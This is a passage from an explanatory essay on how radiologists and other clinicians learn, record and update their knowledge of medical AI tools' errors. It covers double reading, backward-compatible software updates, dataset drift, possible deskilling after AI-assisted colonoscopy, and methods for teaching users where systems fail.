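If all five colleagues kept looking, the group would have a 63 per cent chance of meeting a counterexample, assuming that the reader recognised it. But if the consultant announces her rule first and the others stop looking, the chance stays at 18 per cent. A year later, all five might say that edge prompts have never caused them any trouble. A newcomer would take this for the experience of five people, although only one of them had checked.

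Shared rules can also weaken double reading. Procter and colleagues point out that people trust two readings that agree because the readers made them independently. Suppose a reader who examines an edge prompt recognises a cancer there 80 per cent of the time, and one who skips the prompt still finds it 50 per cent of the time during her ordinary search. If their errors are otherwise independent, both readers miss the cancer 4 per cent of the time when neither follows a rule to skip edge prompts, 10 per cent when one does, and 25 per cent when both do.

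| Readers who skip edge prompts | Chance that both miss the cancer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |
| One | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% |

A vote among colleagues would not reliably weed out false rules. Only one of the three PROMAM readers noticed that the program marked streaks of fibrous tissue, so a majority vote would have rejected that rule even though it was true. The mistaken belief that the program looked for asymmetry was more widespread and could have won a vote.

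A rule is hardest to correct once it has become natural, in Procter and colleagues' sense. While a reader still says aloud that she is skipping a prompt because it lies at the edge, a colleague can ask how she knows. Once everyone skips such prompts, nobody mentions them. Passing on the evidence along with the rule would help. A newcomer who hears "I checked 40 and found nothing, but we have no follow-up" has more reason to look for herself than one who hears only "ignore those".

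### A written biography of the system

Procter and colleagues propose a written version of the biography. For each case, it would record the AI's output, how the clinician used it, what she decided and why, and the true diagnosis once known. Users could search it for cases similar to a new one and check whether the system's performance was changing. Auditors could use it to see how clinicians had reached their decisions. The researchers report no trial of the idea.

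Part of the written biography has a precedent. Procter and colleagues cite work by Cai and colleagues, who noticed that pathologists examining prostate biopsies sometimes looked online for similar images. Cai's team built a program that finds similar images among cases with a known diagnosis. The biography would add the AI's result for each case.

In a hypothetical case, a radiologist sees a prompt for a mass at the edge of the film in a woman with dense breast tissue. She remembers such prompts as harmless. She searches for earlier prompts of the same type, in the same place, in similar tissue and from the same software version, and finds 400.

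| What readers did | Prompts | Cancers at the marked spot |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled the woman | 20 | 2 |
| Dismissed the prompt, and the woman's next screening has since taken place | 251 | 1 |
| Dismissed the prompt, and her next screening is still to come | 129 | Not yet known |

If the 129 recent cases turn out like the 251 older ones, the 380 dismissed prompts will include about 1.5 cancers. Adding the two from the recalled women gives 3.5 cancers in 400 prompts, or about 0.9 per cent. In the earlier example, a check was worthwhile above 0.625 per cent, so by that standard she should look at the prompt properly. However, the estimate depends on only three known cancers, so the true figure could plausibly be a third as high or three times as high.

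She sees a fold of skin that was also there on the previous film, so she dismisses the prompt and records her reason. If the second reader asks, she can tell him how often such prompts have turned out to be cancer and why this one probably isn't. She leaves the outcome blank in the record, and in Britain, where screening is every three years, it may stay blank until the next round.

### Would it work in a busy department?

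**Workload.** The Thai radiologists whom Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed read about 31 chest X-rays a day. They considered a way to report errors essential, particularly for recurring false alarms, such as those caused by nipples, heart monitor leads or bone. But one of the ten AI experts also interviewed warned that adding one click to a task that doctors do 100 times means 100 extra clicks. Record-keeping would take a radiologist about five minutes a day at ten seconds per X-ray, and more than 15 minutes at 30 seconds.

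A hospital could save time by copying the AI's output and the final decision automatically, and asking for a reason only when the two differ. This would suit a system that is usually right, but nearly every prompt from an aid like the ImageChecker is false, so the radiologist would have to give a reason almost every time. She could instead explain a random one in 20 of these cases. Some of the AI experts also wanted doctors to record more than whether the AI was right, because an experienced doctor can add what kind of error it was, where it occurred and what caused it. A menu of common causes would make this quick, but a reader who had found a new kind of error would have to file it under "other", where colleagues would be unlikely to find it. Procter and colleagues accept that validating and auditing AI may use up some of the time it saves.

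The more closely earlier cases must match the current one, the more relevant they are, but the fewer there are to compare. Suppose a clinic collects 10,000 prompts a year and describes each by two types of finding, six regions, two views, four levels of tissue density and three software versions. That gives 288 combinations, with an average of about 35 prompts each. If one prompt in 100 lies on a cancer, most combinations will contain no cancers.

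Procter and colleagues suggest that finding no match could warn the user that a case is unusual and the AI's output less reliable. This is reasonable if the search covers features that affect the system's accuracy. Otherwise, the user may only have found a rare combination of features that has no effect on accuracy.

Misses are a bigger problem, because the software leaves no prompt to search for. The radiologist could look up unmarked films of dense breasts, but she would get thousands of results and perhaps one or two known cancers. If ten clinics of this size used the same software and pooled their records, they would have about 40 missed cancers a year to learn from, assuming they eventually found out about all of them.

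A new record would also be misleading at first. A cancer that causes symptoms may be found within months, while a woman without cancer has no result until her next screening. In the first three years, the only dismissed prompts with a known outcome would therefore be those that proved to be cancer, and someone who searched the record without allowing for this delay would conclude that dismissing a prompt is always a mistake. The record should count only women whose next screening has already taken place, as the calculation above did, although its figures will then always be several years old.

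**Privacy.** A search for similar cases may show a woman's images to staff who are not treating her. Removing names offers less protection when her case is rare, and radiologists would most want to see a precedent for rare cases. Privacy is even harder to protect when hospitals pool their cases. Hospitals using Veye Lung Nodules did not share even their error figures, partly because of rules on handling information.

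The record would also expose staff by showing who had dismissed a mark that turned out to be on a cancer. Procter and colleagues want the biography both to help colleagues learn and to provide evidence of how they made their decisions. A radiologist who expects an inquiry to read her reasons may write the most defensible ones. "Skin fold, unchanged" is safer to put on file than "it always marks that", even when the second was the real reason and would have taught her colleagues more about the tool. Radiologists in British breast screening already undergo regular performance audits, but writing a reason for each dismissed mark would be new to them. A hospital could keep the learning record separate from the one it uses to judge staff, though a court might still ask for both.

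### Audits and incident reports as shared memory

Several existing kinds of record do part of what Procter and colleagues have in mind.

| Record | What it preserves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Validation before the launch of an AI system | The system's results on local cases | How staff respond to it |
| London audit of radiotherapy outlines | The software's outline and the final one | Which of the two was more accurate, in most cases |
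| Clinicians' evaluations of sepsis alerts | Each alert and what the clinician made of it | Patients with sepsis who set off no alert |
| Second look at an AI system's discrepancies | Common causes of error | Errors on which the AI and the radiologist agreed |
| Incident reports | Events that someone noticed and thought serious | Errors that nobody noticed, and most false alarms |

A Swedish radiologist recalled that colleagues had tested the AI on between 100 and 1,000 cases before the department started using it, to see how it performed on their own patients and machines. Such a test gives everyone, including people who join later, the same starting point. But 1,000 scans may include only a few examples of any one abnormality, so the test could easily miss a specific weakness.

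*Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* comes closest to a written record of an AI's typical errors that colleagues can consult. An independent consultant re-examined cases in which the AI's output was discrepant and identified common causes of false positives, including shadows from the nipple and the shoulder blade, and blood vessels seen end-on. The article illustrates these with X-rays, so a newcomer can see what each one looks like. The Thai radiologists also complained about false alarms caused by nipples, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one department. Neither source gives a count, so readers can't tell how often these errors occur or how many of the marks on nipples might cover a real abnormality.

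The London radiotherapy audit included counts, and it showed that some of the staff's edits were mistaken. Colleagues with the same habit would have had no reason to question those edits. The department also set the software to add a millimetre around the spinal cord, so staff no longer had to remember that correction or pass it on.

Clinicians evaluated most of the sepsis system's alerts, which suggests that they will keep a record if it takes little effort and is part of their normal work. But responding quickly to an alert takes less effort than writing a reason.

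Many hospitals also have a system for reporting events that harmed a patient or could have. Few staff would report an AI's harmless mark on a nipple, but they might well report a cancer that it had passed as normal. Incident reports could therefore add the errors that users are slowest to learn from their own cases. For this to work, the form would need fields for whether staff had used an AI system and what its output was, because the person reporting a late diagnosis may not know that software had cleared the original image. A department could not calculate a miss rate from these reports, since they omit the cancers the AI found and any misses that never came to light, but it could use them to choose which kinds of case to audit next.

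## What makes a learned model go out of date

A department's knowledge of an AI system, whether remembered or recorded, comes from cases it has handled. This knowledge is a good guide to the next case only while the software, the patients and the users stay much the same.

### When the software changes

Vendors usually update software to make it more accurate, but a more accurate version can do harm if its errors fall in new places. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), an account by some of the researchers who studied this problem, complains that developers take no account of what users have learned to trust. In the study itself, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, propose a score for the compatibility of an update with users' earlier experience:

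$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}.$$

Suppose the old version of a tool gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a radiologist has learned to catch its 10 errors. The new version gets 94 right.

| | Old version right | Old version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version right | 85 | 9 | 94 |
| New version wrong | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

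The compatibility is 85/90, or about 94 per cent. If the radiologist still checks only the kinds of case the old version got wrong, she catches one error, checks nine correct outputs needlessly and lets five errors through, whereas before the update she let none through. Another update might also reach 94 per cent accuracy by fixing four of the old errors and adding no new ones. Its compatibility would be 100 per cent, and she would still catch every error with her old rule.

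The compatibility score of 94 per cent is high because the new version makes only six errors. Even if all six were new, the score would still be 84/90, or 93 per cent. In screening, the many healthy cases can hide a problem. Suppose the old version was right about 850 healthy women and seven women with cancer, and the new version is right about all of them except two of the women with cancer. The overall score is 855/857, or 99.8 per cent, but the score for cancers alone is 5/7, or 71 per cent. A hospital would need a separate score for each kind of case.

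The researchers used the game with Marvin, the assistant whose errors players had to learn, to see how people cope with updates. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter account of the study, describes the set-up. Players worked through 150 rounds, and at the 75th the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85 per cent of the time instead of 80. Players did better after the update if it was compatible with the old version, but worse if it introduced new errors, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Their results later levelled off again as they got used to the new version.

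The pay-offs described earlier show why new errors reduce a player's earnings so sharply. A player who knows all of the old Marvin's errors earns $3.20 over 100 objects. Suppose the new Marvin makes 15 errors, five of them on objects where she has learned to trust it. If she keeps her old rule, she earns 75 × 4 − 5 × 16 cents, or $2.20. If she learned the new pattern, she would earn $3.40.

The experiment supports the claim that an update can make a user's rule harmful, but users would probably take longer to recover in a clinic, where they find out about misses late, if at all.

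New errors are common when developers retrain a model in the ordinary way. Bansal and colleagues retrained models on more data for three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a hospital patient would die and whether a borrower would default. The new models were more accurate, but their compatibility with the old ones was often low. Ordinary training adds no extra penalty for errors on cases where users have learned to trust the model.

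The researchers therefore add a penalty for new errors. If $L$ is the ordinary training loss, which measures how wrong the new version is over all cases, they minimise

$$L_c = L + \lambda D,$$

where $D$ measures how wrong it is on the cases that the old version got right, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. Treating the loss as a simple count of errors shows what the penalty does. With $\lambda = 1$, each new error counts twice and each old error once. The version in the table, with five new errors and one old one, scores 11. A version with two new errors and six old ones scores 10, so training would prefer it, although it gets only 92 cases right instead of 94. The radiologist with the old rule would let two errors through instead of five.

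Bansal reports that, on the three tasks, the first gains in compatibility generally reduced accuracy only slightly, while later gains reduced it more. Penalising new errors also worked better than two alternatives that trained the new version to imitate the old one.

A single penalty treats all users alike, although they may rely on the system for different cases. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to each user to improve the trade-off. In one test, the "users" were six groups of records sorted by family role, such as husband or own child. The best of eight personalised versions improved the trade-off by 10 per cent on average, and three of the eight made it worse. For a single group the result ranged from a 22 per cent loss to a 72 per cent gain. Personalisation also creates a new problem for a hospital, because if each radiologist had her own version of the software,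 a colleague's rule about its errors might not hold for hers.

An update can also make a rule out of date by removing an error. After the London radiotherapy department changed its software settings for the spinal cord, anyone who kept widening the outline from habit would have made it too wide.

### When the cases change

An AI system's error rate can change even when its software doesn't, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, opens a clinic in another town or starts to see different patients. This change, called drift, has two effects on the rules users have learned about the system's errors.

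Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. The imaginary aid, for example, finds 29 of 30 calcifications but only 16 of 30 masses. If masses rise from half of all cancers to three-quarters, its overall sensitivity falls from 75 to 64 per cent. The hospital's figure is then out of date, but a radiologist who knows that the aid is weak on masses still has a correct rule, which she now needs to apply more often.

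A new scanner can make more of her knowledge outdated. If it sharpens the edges of masses or adds noise that looks like calcium, the aid's error rate for each kind of finding may change, and her rule about masses may become false.

A new group of patients can also make a doctor's learned model go out of date. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera while software marks possible polyps (growths that may become cancer). They warn that early signs of cancer can look different in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, and that the software's training images may not have covered this. At the start of the study, these patients made up 26 per cent of those seen by less experienced doctors and 8 per cent of those seen by experienced ones. Two doctors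 could therefore learn different rules about when the same software makes errors, and either rule might fail if they swapped patients.

The Covid-19 pandemic caused a well-known case of drift. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert made by Epic Systems. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the alert was going off when it shouldn't. The model had learned how fever relates to bacterial sepsis, but many patients now had fevers caused by a virus. Wong and colleagues (2021) counted the same model's alerts at 24 American hospitals around the start of the pandemic. Daily alerts rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, so the number of alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of the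 extra alerts may have been correct, since many of the new patients were very ill.

Staff probably noticed this change before any statistical check detected it, because they received the extra alerts. If the model had instead begun to miss more cases of sepsis, they would have had much less to notice.

Whether users or monitoring will notice first depends on the kind of change. Suppose a detection aid flags 15.5 per cent of women, and a new X-ray machine raises this to 20 per cent. A radiologist who reads 100 women's mammograms a week would have seen 15 or 16 flagged on average, but chance would usually put the number anywhere from nine to 22, so 20 flags in a week would not strike her as odd. Ten such radiologists together read 1,000 a week, for which the usual range is 133 to 177. A department that counted its flags would therefore see 200 as a warning in the first week, even without knowing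 which women had cancer.

A rise in misses takes longer to notice, because someone has to learn the true diagnosis. If the aid's miss rate doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, it would miss about eight of the radiologist's 40 cancers a year instead of four. Even if she heard about every miss, she would have a 44 per cent chance of seeing seven or fewer, which could also happen in a year at the old rate. Pooling ten radiologists' cases helps here too, although the true diagnoses arrive no sooner.

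Users can notice a change that overall counts may miss when the new errors look different from the old ones. A radiologist who sees the aid mark a pacemaker wire for the first time can tell at once that something has changed, while the department's weekly count would barely change. If she records the error, as in the proposed biography of the system, colleagues can check whether they have seen it too.

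### When the user changes

Users get better at their work, get tired, change their habits and may lose skills they no longer practise. Some of these changes happen within a day. At a Montreal hospital, *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* compared colonoscopies early and late in each doctor's schedule. With the detection software on, doctors found at least one adenoma (a polyp that can turn into cancer) in 49.9 per cent of their first three examinations and 39.9 per cent of later ones. Without it, the rate stayed at about 40 per cent. The software's advantage had disappeared by the fourth patient, perhaps because doctors had stopped attending to its alerts.

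Clinicians worry more about a slower change, in which doctors who have software pointing out polyps every day may become worse at finding them without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this at four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial that used the software on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations from the three months before AI arrived with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the AI arrived, while doctors were getting used to it.

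The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using AI, and another in which mammogram readers found fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

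However, the patients and the workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that doctors might have detected growths less often simply because they were busier or more tired. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

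Budzyń and colleagues note that the later patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, since men have more adenomas. But the later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The adjustment accounted for sex and age, but it could not account for unrecorded differences.

Much of the fall came from a few doctors. The five women among the 19 doctors had found adenomas in 37.5 per cent of their patients, and this fell to 22.4 per cent. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them patients of the five women. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest. This could mean that the best detectors had the most skill to lose, or it could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend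 to be followed by more ordinary ones whatever happens in between.

The harm to patients is uncertain too. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), but the study was too small to rule out a modest fall.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill. In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues have since followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

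| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance had changed significantly once the software was removed. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ran from 24 per cent lower odds to 12 per cent higher, so a lasting fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely. A loss confined to smaller polyps would not have shown up.

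The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary, which fits a change of habit better than a loss of skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it. If they paid the software little attention, they had little reason to change how they searched.

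A third study gives evidence against a loss of skill, even among doctors who still use AI for some patients. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises three years of data on 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors who had found many adenomas beforehand continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors also improve through practice over three years, which could have hidden a small loss.

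Together, these studies make it doubtful that experienced doctors suffer a large and lasting loss of skill, though a smaller or temporary loss remains possible. In a reply published with readers' letters, the Polish researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test it.

### How a loss of skill weakens the yardstick

Any decline in unaided skill would matter even when the software is on, because users judge an AI system largely by their own reading. In the earlier example of 1,000 cancers, a radiologist who found only 40 of the 100 that her detection aid missed estimated the aid's miss rate at 5 per cent, when it was actually 10.

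Suppose that years of relying on marks have made her worse at searching unmarked films. She still finds 760 of the cancers that the aid marks, but now only 20 of those it misses. From her own cases, she would estimate its miss rate at 20/780, or 2.6 per cent. The rate would seem to have halved because she now notices fewer of the aid's errors, and this may lead her to check even less. Her own total has fallen only from 800 to 780, so a routine audit of her results might not raise concern.

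The same problem can affect trials. Researchers usually measure the benefit of AI by comparing doctors who have it with doctors who don't. In the Polish data, AI appears to raise detection from 22.4 per cent on AI-free days to 25.3 per cent in the same months. But detection with AI was 3 points lower than it had been before AI arrived. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because their control groups included doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. This could only have happened in trials where the control-group doctors also used AI regularly.

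van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also entitled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, do not think hospitals should respond by giving up AI. They argue that doctors may reasonably practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and spend the attention on something else, such as inspecting parts of the bowel that are hard to see. This becomes unsafe if nobody keeps the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend regular work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

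With separate audits, a hospital could also measure how well its doctors perform without AI, and so tell whether an apparent improvement in the software was real. It would need to do this before introducing the AI, because afterwards it could no longer observe doctors who had never used it.

### Telling users about an update

Users can adjust to new software only if they know it has changed. Medical device rules deal mainly with what the maker must tell the regulator. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must generally review any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness before the maker introduces it. A 2022 law also lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes, which the maker can then carry out without a new application. The law allows the FDA to require labelling that keeps the device safe to use as it changes, and a notice if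 the device fails to work as intended under the plan. FDA guidance recommends that the labelling warn users that updates may alter the device's performance.

The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to describe in the instructions for use any changes to the system and its performance that they planned at its first assessment. The instructions will also have to cover maintenance, including software updates.

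A user with a learned rule most needs a list of the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, but neither the American law nor this part of the AI Act requires one. In the example of 100 cases, a notice that accuracy had risen from 90 to 94 per cent would be true but might lead the radiologist to check less. If the notice described the five new errors, she would know where to look. Any notice may also fail to reach her if the vendor sends it to the hospital's IT department.

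Hosted language models are harder to keep track of because they run on the provider's computers, and the provider can change the model, its built-in instructions or its safety filters without the hospital installing anything. The device rules also usually do not cover a general-purpose model that its provider does not offer for a medical purpose, even if doctors use it for letters or summaries. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84 per cent in March 2023 to 51 per cent in June. That model is long out of date and the task is not a clinical one, but a user who had learned to trust it in March could not have known from the unchanged product name that it was now less accurate.

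Some providers let customers stay on a dated version for a time, which keeps users' rules valid for longer. When the provider withdraws that version, users face all the accumulated changes at once.

A hospital can also test for changes itself by keeping a fixed set of cases with known answers and running them again after each update, or every month if the provider doesn't announce updates. If the old version got 180 of 200 cases right and the new version gets the same 180 right, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the new version gets wrong fewer than about one in 60 of the cases the old version would get right. To say the same about missed cancers, it would need enough cancers in the set. A language model can also give different answers to the same question on the same day, so the hospital would have to run each case several times to tell a changed model from ordinary variation.

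## Ways to teach users where a system fails

A hospital that reruns a fixed set of cases after every update will find errors that its clinicians might not encounter for years. It then has to teach clinicians about those errors, and recent evidence suggests they need the help. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians were right 70.8 per cent of the time on their own and 82.6 per cent with a language model. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer only 64.6 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 51 to 78). Physicians also missed good advice, taking the model's answer only 64.3 per cent of the time when they had been wrong and it was right.

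Researchers have proposed several ways to teach users faster than experience does.

| Method | What the user gets | What it could change in her informal model |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | A sentence on how the system performs on one kind of case | Adds a rule with a measured error rate |
| Introductory training | Practice cases with the right answers, before real work starts | Adds rules and corrects expectations she already has |
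| Seeded cases | Planted errors, now and then, during ordinary work | Keeps a rare kind of error in mind |
| Confidence score | An estimate of how likely each output is to be right | Perhaps nothing, since the score judges the case for her |
| Checklist | Questions to answer before she decides | Turns a rule she already knows into a routine |

### Written descriptions of behaviour

A developer who has tested a detection aid on masses can tell radiologists how many it missed. Radiologists can read that figure in a minute, but one who sees four misses a year would need years to learn it from experience. The developer's figure is also uncertain. If the aid found 16 of 30 masses, its true sensitivity for masses could plausibly be anywhere between about 35 and 70 per cent.

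In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested descriptions of an AI system's weaknesses on 225 online workers. Each worker did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or naming birds. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answers, and some saw the answers plus a description whenever a case belonged to a group the AI was bad at. A description might be, for example, that the AI confused two kinds of bird 80 per cent of the time.

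The researchers made up the AI's answers to control its errors. Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, two of the five in one group where it was weak, and one of the five in the other. Its overall accuracy was 73 per cent, although the researchers told participants it was 90 per cent.

| Task | Where the AI was weak | Accuracy with descriptions, compared with no AI | Accuracy on the weak groups |
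|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Very short reviews; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Higher, by 6 to 22 points | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Higher, by up to 16 points | Better on woodpeckers than with the AI's answer alone |

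Participants who saw descriptions did significantly better overall than people who had no AI, but not significantly better than those who saw the AI's answers without descriptions, so the AI itself may account for much of the improvement. The woodpecker results are the clearest evidence that the descriptions helped. People could tell the two species apart when they worked alone, did worse when they saw the AI's wrong answers, and did well again when a description warned them.

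With the satellite images, people were already right about 90 per cent of the time without help. They noticed the AI's errors themselves, so a warning added little. With the hotel reviews, participants who knew that the AI was probably wrong still could not tell whether a review was fake. They could still have used the description by reversing the AI's answer on all ten reviews in the weak groups. Since a review is either genuine or fake, this would have got seven of the ten right. If they had also accepted the AI's answer on all the others, they would have scored 87 per cent overall. The participants evidently did not do this, and on average they scored below the AI's own 73 per cent.

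Descriptions therefore help most with errors that users would overlook but can correct once warned. As with the hotel reviews, a warning may not be enough for users to correct some of a mammogram aid's misses. Telling a radiologist that the aid misses faint masses gives her a reason to search harder, but she may not be able to find them either.

Cabrera and colleagues expected descriptions to raise trust as well, and asked participants how much they trusted the AI, how helpful it was and whether they would use it again. None of these ratings changed significantly. The researchers also think the warnings encouraged people to rely on the AI in cases without a warning, because its errors now seemed confined to certain groups. This would be useful if the list of weaknesses were complete, but otherwise users might take the lack of a warning as reassurance, much as mammogram readers did with the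 lack of a prompt.

Participants with descriptions improved over the 30 cases, by roughly 18 percentage points in the review task and 9 in the bird task. So people seem to need some practice even with a written description. The session lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show whether people would remember the descriptions or begin to skip them.

### Training before the first real case

*Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists asked about the system's known strengths and limitations, its "subjective point-of-view" and what its designers had optimised it for, as well as why it had reached a particular result. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion, such as the standards a colleague applies and how well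 these match their own.

Such information can help a user predict errors before she has seen any. The Singapore clinic had set its chest X-ray tool to flag more films so that it would miss fewer abnormalities. A new doctor who heard this on her first day would expect false alarms without having to discover them case by case. *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI* (Lee, Choo and Thilarajah, 2024) likewise reports interviews with 12 health professionals and four students about how to introduce AI to people without technical training. Such interviews show what clinicians want to be told, but only a trial could show whether telling them improves their decisions.

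Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tested online workers with questions about Wikipedia passages and a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty people worked through nine lessons. In each one they answered a question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and looked at two contrasting examples along with words typical of the topic. They then wrote down a rule in their own words. After the lessons they got 15 new questions without feedback, and could either answer each one themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer.

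Only 25 of the 50 people wrote the right rules. Some wrote rules that were too broad, such as saying the AI was good at questions about "people" instead of musicians. Those who wrote the right rules scored 62.8 out of 100 for how closely the words of their answers matched the correct ones, while the others scored 53.5. This difference may overstate the value of the rules, because people who worked them out may also have been better at the questions.

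As a group, the people who took the lessons scored about the same as 50 untaught people who could see the AI's answers (58.2 and 57.6). They did better on the questions they answered themselves but worse on those they left to the AI. Even people who had written the right rule often failed to follow it.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore gave people the rules ready-made. Their program, IntegrAI, looks for groups of similar cases where users would do better if they changed their habits. It measures the gain from teaching a lesson about a group $N$ as

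$$G(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \left( \ell_i^{\text{habit}} - \ell_i^{\text{lesson}} \right),$$

where $\ell_i^{\text{habit}}$ is the expected error on case $i$ if the user acts as she does now, and $\ell_i^{\text{lesson}}$ is the error if she follows the lesson.

Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 images of empty roads at night, while people alone are right on 70. If people use the AI's answer on 20 of these images, chosen at random, they will get about 74 right. Teaching them to use the AI's answer on all such images would raise this to 90, a gain of 16. If they already used its answer every time, the lesson would gain nothing. The formula also helps explain the result for the satellite images, where the descriptions were true but people were already correcting the errors.

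A language model then describes each group in words. It writes a first description from a sample of cases, and the program looks for counterexamples that the description fails to sort correctly. For example, one early description covered highways at night in any weather. The program found a busy city street that was too similar to this description, so the language model added that the highways were uncongested.

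The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image-recognition program. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. About 50 people took part in each condition. Everyone who worked with an AI first saw a card giving its average accuracy and its accuracy on a few types of cases. Some people also took the lessons, and some saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI on cases that matched a lesson.

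| Help given | Traffic lights: correct | Time per image | Questions: correct | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.5% | 5.4 s | 52.8% | 30.6 s |
| AI and card | 77.2% | 7.8 s | 75.0% | 23.6 s |
| AI, card and lessons | 82.6% | 5.9 s | 74.4% | 21.0 s |
| AI, card and recommendations | 81.4% | 8.7 s | 69.8% | 29.5 s |
| AI, card, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 7.6 s | 73.7% | 22.9 s |

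Lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People who had taken the lessons also used the AI's answer more often, on 25.5 per cent of images compared with 16.5 per cent. This shows that they relied on the AI more, but not whether they would have said they trusted it more.

It is less clear whether IntegrAI's choice of lessons mattered. Another group practised with feedback on examples chosen by a different method, without a description of the wider group of cases. They got 80.4 per cent right, which isn't significantly better than no lessons. But it is only 2.2 points below IntegrAI's result, with a standard error of about 1.9 points on the difference, so practice with feedback may have produced much of the gain.

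On the multiple-choice questions, the lessons had no effect. GPT-3.5 was far better at them than the participants, and it often wrote in its one-sentence explanations that it could not answer. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people could already tell when to doubt it.

A hospital could adapt this kind of training by having radiologists read practice films with known diagnoses, alongside the aid's marks and a short description of each of the aid's weaknesses. It would first need to record how its own radiologists use the aid, since the value of a lesson depends on their habits. Medical students might need different lessons from consultants. The hospital would also need to check the lessons after each update to the aid.

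### Planting errors in the normal workload

Users forget their training if they rarely meet the errors it describes. To prevent this, Alberdi and colleagues proposed showing mammogram readers invented cases rarely, but often enough to "refresh their memory" of the errors a detection aid can make. They did not test the idea, and they warned that somebody would need to check whether a clinic would accept it.

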